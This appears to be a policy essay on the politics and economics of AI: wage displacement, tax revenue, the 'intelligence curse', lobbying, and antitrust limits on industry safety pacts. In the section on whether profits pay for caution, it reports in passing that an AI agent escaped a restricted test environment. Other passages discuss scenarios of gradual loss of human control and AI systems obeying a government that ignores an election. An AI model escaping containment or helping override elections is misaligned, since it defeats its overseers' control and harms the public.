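Voters who fear for their pay may be turning against whoever governs, more than toward any particular AI policy. The spread of robots helped the Republicans in 2016, when a Democrat was president, and it helped parties outside the mainstream in Europe. Anger about AI helped the Democrats in 2026, when a Republican was president. If voters are reacting this way, a government could pass strong AI rules and still lose the next election because wages kept falling, and its successor could repeal the rules.

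Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 that sets tough safety standards and requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. Democrats may hold 56 Senate seats and would then need only four Republican votes, but President Trump would still have to sign the bill. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect Democrats to divide because their new members agree on little and voters will judge the results in 2028. Anton Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, sees the best chance for legislation between the midterms and the next primaries.

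Public opinion gives some rules a better chance of lasting than others. AP-NORC found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want AI under human control and workers protected, but differ on environmental harm and competition with other countries. However, 39% trust neither party to handle AI well.

Safety rules also do little for displaced workers. A law that requires developers to test models for dangerous abilities does not protect a call-center employee's job. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at a Newsweek event, "I don't think we have a robust policy response". He suggested training and rules on AI-related layoffs, but acknowledged that officials would struggle to identify which layoffs AI had caused.

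Without such a policy, voters may turn to bans. Hashim reports a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in US data center capacity. A moratorium, like any shortage of compute, would protect wages for a while but enrich companies that already own chips. Developers could build elsewhere, and existing models would be no safer.

### What happens to tax revenue

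In the 2025 fiscal year, payroll taxes raised about a third of US federal revenue and the individual income tax about half, according to Treasury figures. Part of the income tax falls on dividends and business profits, but taxes linked to employment still bring in roughly three-quarters of federal revenue. In Britain, they bring in more than 42% of tax receipts.

Suppose an economy produces $100, of which workers receive $55 and owners $45. The government taxes wages at 25% and owners' income at 15%, so it collects $13.75 plus $6.75, or $20.50. If AI moves $10 from workers to owners, the government collects $11.25 plus $8.25, or $19.50. Revenue falls by $1, or about 5%. If the $10 instead goes to a foreign AI supplier that pays no tax in the country, revenue falls by $2.50.

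At the example's tax rates, the fall in the business sector's labor share since early 2000 would now cost the government about 0.8% of GDP a year.

A lower share need not mean fewer dollars of revenue. In the example, output has to grow by only about 5% to bring revenue back to $20.50. Output grew by 18% in the earlier 100-task economy, where machines took over ten tasks and capital was plentiful. Growth that large would raise revenue, though deductions for new machines would reduce the gain.

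Supporting displaced workers costs the government much more than the taxes it loses. If it replaces half of the $10 in lost pay, it spends $5 and has to raise $6 in total, including the lost taxes. To raise that from owners, it would have to tax their $55 at 26% instead of 15%. Colantone notes in an article from Bocconi University that firms adopting robots tend to be successful, so at least in principle they produce income that governments can redistribute. That makes automation easier to compensate for than import competition, which destroyed whole industrial districts.

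A budget shortfall could leave a government unable to compensate the workers who lose, adding to the anger that gets rules overturned. The government may also hesitate to restrict an industry whose growth and taxes it has come to need. The shortfall would not directly close a regulator, because testing AI models costs little compared with pensions or health care.

### The "intelligence curse"

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies look after people partly because they need them. States educate children and keep roads safe because healthy, skilled workers pay taxes and staff offices and armies. If AI does that work, governments and companies get little return from investing in people and have less reason to do it.

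Some writers compare an economy where AI displaces wages to an oil-rich state, whose government relies on resource income and so depends less on its citizens' taxes and consent. Many oil-rich states have done worse than countries with more varied economies at raising ordinary people's living standards. Economists call this the resource curse.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument to companies and culture. These systems roughly serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need people to run. As AI replaces human participation, the second safeguard weakens, and people's loss of influence in one area worsens their losses in others. For example, those who control the economy can shape laws and public debate. Kulveit and colleagues think this could permanently end human control over society,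 even without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or an AI that sets out to seize power.

The earlier example based on Restrepo's model shows how far workers' bargaining power could fall. A strike by every worker would halve output when the economy has 1,000 units of compute, but would reduce it by only 1% when the economy has 99,000. Today a general strike would stop far more than the 53% of output that workers receive, because most machines are useless without people to run them. Workers could therefore lose more influence than the fall in the labor share suggests, even though nobody's pay falls in the example.

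### Is the comparison with oil states right?

Political scientists disagree about whether oil income makes countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries back to 1800 and found that rising oil and mineral income did not make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments took over much of the income that had gone to foreign oil companies. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it remained one.

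If Andersen and Ross are right, the resource curse depends on who receives the income. AI income goes first to companies, many of which need customers, and a government that taxes those companies still depends on private businesses. The comparison with AI would fit better if a state owned the AI systems.

Retired people are another counterexample. Most of them can't strike, and they pay less in taxes than workers do, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and rarely dare to cut them. Retirees have influence because they vote. But these governments still need other people's labor, and no democracy has yet gone without most of its workers. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse to help a government ignore an election, but AI systems that replaced them might comply.

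*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. The data center votes are one reason to doubt this, since people who fear losing influence can use the influence they still have to slow AI down. The intelligence curse remains a forecast based on an analogy, and nobody has yet measured whether governments do less for their citizens as AI takes over work.

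### Taxes on consumption, capital or compute

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, propose changing the tax system in two stages. As labor's share shrinks, governments would first rely more on consumption taxes. If households consume two-thirds of output, an extra 1.5% consumption tax would replace the $1 lost in the example above.

Displaced workers would pay that tax too, and they spend nearly everything they earn. Owners who reinvest their income would pay little until they spent it. The tax therefore protects workers only if the government returns some of the revenue to them as transfers.

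In the second stage, autonomous AI systems produce most output and also use a growing part of it, for example to build more computers. Human consumption may then be too small to tax. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing these systems to harvesting a resource that grows back. Suppose an AI sector is worth $100 and grows by 10% a year. The government can take $10 a year forever, or take 5% of the sector's value each year and let the rest grow. The 5% tax raises only $5 at first, but after about 15 years it raises more than $10 a year. The best rate depends on how much people value income now over income later.

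In the meantime, Korinek and Lockwood want to tax AI services that people consume but not AI that businesses use in production. They would tax a chatbot that plans someone's vacation but not one that answers an insurer's calls, because taxing the second would raise the insurer's costs and discourage investment that makes the whole economy richer. Albrecht's post *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* makes a similar case and distinguishes a tax on owning chips, which is a tax on capital, from a tax on using them. When chips are scarce, their owners would bear most of either tax. Once supply catches up, investors have to earn their normal return after tax, so buyers of computing would bear the tax through higher prices.

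One argument for taxing compute is that existing taxes already favor machines. Suppose a worker will do a job for $30 an hour after tax. With a 25% tax on pay, the employer has to spend $40, so it buys a machine that does the job for $35 an hour, and society wastes $5 an hour. Taxing the machine would correct this, but so would lowering the tax on pay, which would not discourage investment. The government would then have to replace the lost revenue, which is the problem Korinek and Lockwood try to solve.

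### Transfers and broad ownership

Transfers such as a universal basic income can replace lost pay, but recipients depend on each new legislature to continue them. If the intelligence curse is real, a government that no longer needs its citizens could cut the payments.

Ownership gives people a legal claim to income instead. Korinek and Lockwood consider sovereign wealth funds, which invest on the public's behalf, and windfall clauses, in which companies promise in advance to share exceptionally large profits. Sovereign wealth funds take a long time to build. At a 5% return, replacing the $10 in lost pay would require a $200 fund, twice the economy's annual output. If the government saved 2% of output a year and reinvested the returns, building that fund would take about 37 years. At a 10% return, replacing the same pay would take about 19 years of saving.

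A state-owned fund also gives the government income that doesn't depend on its citizens, the condition Drago and Laine fear. A fund that pays every resident directly, as Alaska's oil fund has done since 1982, makes cuts more visible. Shares in individual accounts would go further, but people in need may sell them early and at low prices.

Drago and Laine doubt that such institutions would be stable on their own, because the curse could take hold while people are still building them. They also want developers to spread decentralized AI tools that keep people economically useful. These tools would help while people and AI work better together than apart, but they would help much less once AI can do a job alone.

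### Can governments act before workers lose influence?

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points out that the welfare state, the modern income tax and value added taxes were all responses to major economic changes, and that some came late. Workers could still press for these policies after the changes because employers and armies needed workers. If AI ends that need, policies that are delayed may never be adopted.

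Governments probably have time to change a tax, since the rough estimates above suggest that compute could match human capacity between the mid-2030s and the early 2050s. But a fund that needs 37 years would have to start now, and legislatures have little reason to raise taxes for losses that are so far too small to show up clearly in the statistics.

One compromise would be to pass a law now that would, for example, raise consumption taxes and pay every adult a dividend if the labor share fell below 45%. The official figure would be a poor trigger, since revisions and spending on AI training can move it even when pay hasn't changed. An average over several years, measured after depreciation, would work better. A later legislature could repeal the law, but repeal would be harder once most voters were receiving the dividend.

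## How would concentrated profits affect the stability of AI governance?

Displaced wages would put pressure on AI rules through voters and government budgets, while large pure profits would give the companies that earn them the money and motive to fight or reshape those rules. But a government might find a few rich companies easier to supervise than hundreds of poor ones, and a few companies might find it easier to agree on limits.

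### Why pure profit gives companies a reason to lobby

Suppose a proposed safety rule would cost the AI industry $10 billion a year in pure profit, and a $100 million lobbying campaign has a 5% chance of delaying it by a year. The campaign is worth $500 million to the industry. A company that earns half of the industry's profit expects to gain $250 million, so it would pay for the campaign alone. If 50 equal companies share the profit, each expects to gain only $10 million and would rather let the others pay.

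If competition has removed pure profit, a rule that raises every supplier's costs eventually raises prices, and suppliers go back to earning the normal return. They therefore have less reason to oppose the rule, unless they have already committed their money. Anthropic, for example, has promised to buy about $800 billion of compute. A law that slowed AI development could leave Anthropic, its cloud suppliers and their lenders with large losses, even if none of them had expected more than a normal return. Heavy spending on compute therefore creates opponents of strict limits whether or not anyone has market power.

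Large companies may also welcome some rules. If mandatory testing costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with sales of $50 billion, but half of revenue for a newcomer with sales of $100 million. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, can therefore produce strict rules that keep rivals out, as well as weak rules. Such strict rules could last a long time because the most powerful companies would defend them.

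*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as wanting any federal AI law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and wanting companies that comply to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. These requests don't fit the usual picture of regulatory capture, in which a company seeks lenient treatment. But such a law would still cost small developers a larger share of their revenue than it would cost Anthropic.

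### What campaign money bought in 2026

Super PACs, American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $250 million from the cryptocurrency and AI industries on the 2026 midterm elections, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Crypto accounted for about $170 million, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI.

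*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI groups had spent money in 12 competitive races that news organizations called by the morning after the election, and that their side lost nine. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. However, much of the losing money came from crypto groups, including most of a $64 million effort to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI groups also lost.

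These defeats are weak evidence that money can't buy influence over AI rules. Democrats did well across the country, so many Republicans would have lost however much the AI groups spent. The groups also put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. The two largest networks, Leading the Future and its pro-regulation rival Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries, where fewer people vote and money may have more effect. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) tracks the groups' spending, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes the results.

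Of that, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature. Bores lost the primary, though he said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." White argues that much of the crypto groups' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. A lawmaker who watched the Bores race might reasonably avoid writing an AI bill, and a count of wins and losses would miss that effect.

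The sums were also tiny compared with the profits at stake. Nvidia earns $80 million in operating income in a little over two hours. Leading the Future, funded largely by an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors, still had $34 million in late October. The largest AI companies could afford to spend a hundred times as much if they decided it would protect their profits, and the 2026 results are a poor guide to what would happen then.

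### When a government depends on its suppliers

Korinek and Vipra warn that concentration in the AI market could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power. Companies could gain this power through lobbying or because governments come to depend on them. If two companies supplied the models that ran a country's tax office, hospitals and cyber defenses, a regulator that suspended one of them for breaking a rule would also disrupt the government's own work. The company would know this, so the threat of suspension would do little to deter it.

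Governments can currently choose among several developers that sell models of similar quality, and open-weight models are only some months behind. Governments' dependence on their suppliers would become more serious if one developer gained a lasting lead or if switching systems took years.

### Is a concentrated industry easier to supervise?

A regulator that needs ten specialists inside each developer needs 50 people to oversee five developers and 1,000 to oversee a hundred. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed this kind of inspection in September. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same continuing access as its own employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Anthropic committed to the plan immediately, and Sam Altman said OpenAI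 would match the commitment (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

An early example shows the limits of inspections that need a company's permission. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, although METR did disclose that the redactions mattered to its findings.

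Rivalry was the reason for the secrecy, so a developer without serious competitors would have had less excuse for it, but also less need to please anyone by letting evaluators in. A public regulator could avoid the problem by seeing everything in confidence, as bank supervisors do. That would require a law, whereas METR needed Anthropic's permission. Anthropic has also published its own figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well staff oversee AI agents and how it divides its compute (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). Collecting comparable figures from every developer would be much easier with five companies than with a hundred.

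### Do profits pay for caution?

High profits make it easier for AI developers to afford caution. Suppose two developers each have $10 billion in revenue, but one has costs of $7 billion and the other $9.7 billion. If each delays a model for safety tests and loses 10% of its revenue, the first still makes a profit of $2 billion and the second loses $700 million.

Concentrated profits also give a company more to lose if a rival takes its customers while it pauses development. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment, "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The episode shows that a rich company can pause, but that pausing alone puts it at a competitive disadvantage.

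Developers don't need current profits to pay for safety work. Anthropic lost money on its operations in 2025 and used investors' money. But investors supply that money because they expect large profits later, and the same expectation encourages developers to race. Amodei acknowledges that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". The prospect of a few winners may therefore harm safety more than having a few rich companies helps it.

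### Can a few companies agree on limits?

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

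Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it a week earlier as a way to coordinate a slowdown (Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*). A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss.

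Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Developers measure loss after the first stage of training, so it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stop just short of the limit, use the compute it saved for reinforcement learning and end up with a much more capable model at the same measured loss. Kaplan also considers loss easy to game.

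The quality of the measure determines how many companies can keep an agreement. Suppose that keeping to a limit is worth $10 billion a year to the companies together, split equally, and that the interest rate is 10%. The whole stream of benefits is then worth $110 billion today. A company that secretly breaks the limit takes the full $10 billion a year until the others notice and the agreement collapses.

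- If the others notice after one year, breaking the limit brings in $10 billion. Keeping it is worth more as long as no more than 11 companies share the $110 billion.
- If they notice after three years, breaking it brings in about $27 billion, and the agreement holds only among four companies or fewer.

Concentration helps companies keep an agreement, but so does faster detection of violations, which lets an agreement include more companies. The example fails if breaking the limit gives a company a permanent lead, because the others cannot punish it, and even two companies might not keep an agreement.

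Real agreements have been weaker than the number of companies would suggest. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) describes a declaration that ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed on November 9 with six countries. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so Google's absence leaves a large part of the frontier outside the agreement.

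### When a safety agreement resembles a cartel

The calculation above would apply equally to companies that agreed to keep prices high, which is why competition authorities are suspicious of such deals. A slowdown can raise profits even if the companies never discuss prices. In the earlier example, a $1 billion model has to earn about $576 million a year to cover its cost if it stays useful for two years, but only $315 million if it stays useful for four. If an agreement to slow down doubles a model's useful life and its yearly earnings don't change, the extra $261 million a year is profit.

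How limits on AI development affect profits depends on the type of limit. If every developer has to stop at the same capability, the slower ones catch up, and competition between equally good models pushes prices down. A limit that slows every developer by the same proportion lets the leader keep its lead, and keep charging for it, for longer.

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs rely on public statements (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several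 weeks. The plaintiffs argue that paying subscribers could lose out, though they don't allege that the safety concerns are fake (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

An agreement between competitors may violate antitrust law even if it is meant to improve safety. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court ruled against it. One of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites that case as a reason courts arguably can't weigh safety against lost competition. Almost none of the experts wanted Congress to pass an exemption. Most preferred guidance from the antitrust agencies, such as letters in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a planned agreement. The Chamber,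 a business lobby, chose the experts and published their answers without names, so the survey is better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view is.

The companies lobbied Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep rivals out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions together (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more legal room to work together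 on safety than the debate suggests.

A limit set by law would avoid most of this conflict, since companies that obey a law don't need an agreement with one another. American courts also generally protect companies that lobby jointly for a law. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the AI industry should police itself when the company calling for a slowdown is currently winning the race. A legal limit would answer that objection, but it would depend on legislators, whom the same companies can lobby.

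### If many suppliers earned thin margins

Competition among many suppliers would remove much of the money and motive for lobbying, but not all political influence. American car dealers are mostly small businesses, yet many states restrict carmakers' direct sales to the public. Dealers have influence partly because every legislator has dealers as constituents.

Thin margins would also make voluntary safety commitments fragile. If each developer earns 3% on its sales and careful testing costs 5% of sales, a developer that tests while its rivals don't loses money. If a law requires everyone to test, prices rise by about 5% and margins recover. Safety in a competitive industry therefore depends more on laws, but regulators have more companies to check and little control over foreign suppliers or open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

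Even with hundreds of AI developers, chip design could stay concentrated in a few companies. A government could then supervise compute through those companies and a few cloud companies, but it would face their lobbying power instead of that of the developers.

In OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose limits and write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power." Competition does that, but it also makes the limits harder to agree on and enforce. Breaking up a leading developer could make this worse if each successor kept enough staff and compute to build the most capable models. A merger ban or a rule giving rivals access to chips and data on equal terms would weaken a company's hold on the market without splitting its safety staff.

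### Which remedies work when there is no pure profit?

The remedies for concentrated profits have very different effects if AI income is really a normal return on compute.

| Remedy | If AI income is mostly pure profit | If it is mostly a normal return on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Competition law | Lowers prices where companies block rivals | Does little, because prices are already near cost |
| Limits on prices | Move income from suppliers to buyers | Discourage companies from adding compute |
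| Tax on pure profit | Raises revenue without discouraging investment | Raises almost nothing |
| Public stakes in AI companies | Pay well if the government gets them cheaply | Pay the same as other investments of similar risk |
| Windfall commitments | Pay out if one company becomes extremely profitable | Pay little, because many owners share the income |

Competition law also does little about pure profit that comes from a chip shortage, but a tax on pure profit works in that case too.

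Athey and Scott Morton found that price limits would have to cover both usage and access fees. These limits would create a new target for lobbying. If a supplier sells 10 billion automated tasks a year, persuading the regulator to allow one more dollar per task would be worth $10 billion a year.

A government can tax pure profit without first measuring the normal return, an idea that goes back to the economist E. Cary Brown in 1948. It refunds a fixed share of everything a company invests and takes the same share of everything the investment earns. Suppose the rate is 50%, investors require a 10% return, and a project costs $100 and pays back $110 a year later. After the refund, the company has invested $50 and gets back $55, which is still a 10% return. The government also gets $55 for its $50. If the project pays back $130 instead, each gets $65. The government then collects $10 more than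 a normal return, and the company earns 30%, so it still has reason to invest. Because the government bears half the cost of failures, it doesn't need to work out how much of a successful AI model's income pays for unsuccessful ones.

The difficulty with this tax is the refunds. AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year worldwide, so governments using the tax at 50% would have to pay out up to $500 billion a year before they collected much. Companies could also move profits to countries with lower taxes, for example by having a subsidiary there own the model. The tax would reduce lobbying somewhat, as long as companies couldn't deduct their lobbying expenses. A rule that takes $100 million of a company's pure profit would cost the company's owners only $50 million after tax, so they would spend less to stop it.

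A government that buys a public stake in a company at the market price doesn't capture the company's pure profit, because the price already includes it. Suppose a company has $100 of capital and earns $30 a year, of which $10 is a normal return and $20 is pure profit. If investors expect this to continue and want a 10% return, the company is worth $300. A 10% stake costs $30 and pays $3 a year, the same 10% return the government could have earned elsewhere. The government gains more only if profits turn out higher than investors expected, or if companies give it shares for free, which amounts to a tax on their owners.

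Regulation can also weaken when a government owns a stake in an AI company. A government with 10% of a company worth $1 trillion loses $20 billion if a safety rule cuts the company's value by a fifth. A fund that owns a small part of every company has a smaller conflict of interest, since income that AI suppliers lose may go to other companies it owns.

A windfall commitment, a company's promise to share exceptionally large profits, is easy to sign because it costs little today. But if the profit threshold applies to each company separately, large combined profits can go unshared. If ten companies each promised half of any annual profit above $500 billion, and each earned $400 billion, they would make $4 trillion together and share nothing. Nvidia, at its current rate of about $310 billion a year in operating income, would also owe nothing. A threshold based on the whole industry's profits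 would avoid this problem.

Companies can also abandon such promises before they pay out. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above that was to go to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the caps in its 2025 restructuring, and the nonprofit received a stake of about 26% instead. A commitment would be harder to abandon if it were in a contract that a government or another outsider could enforce in court.
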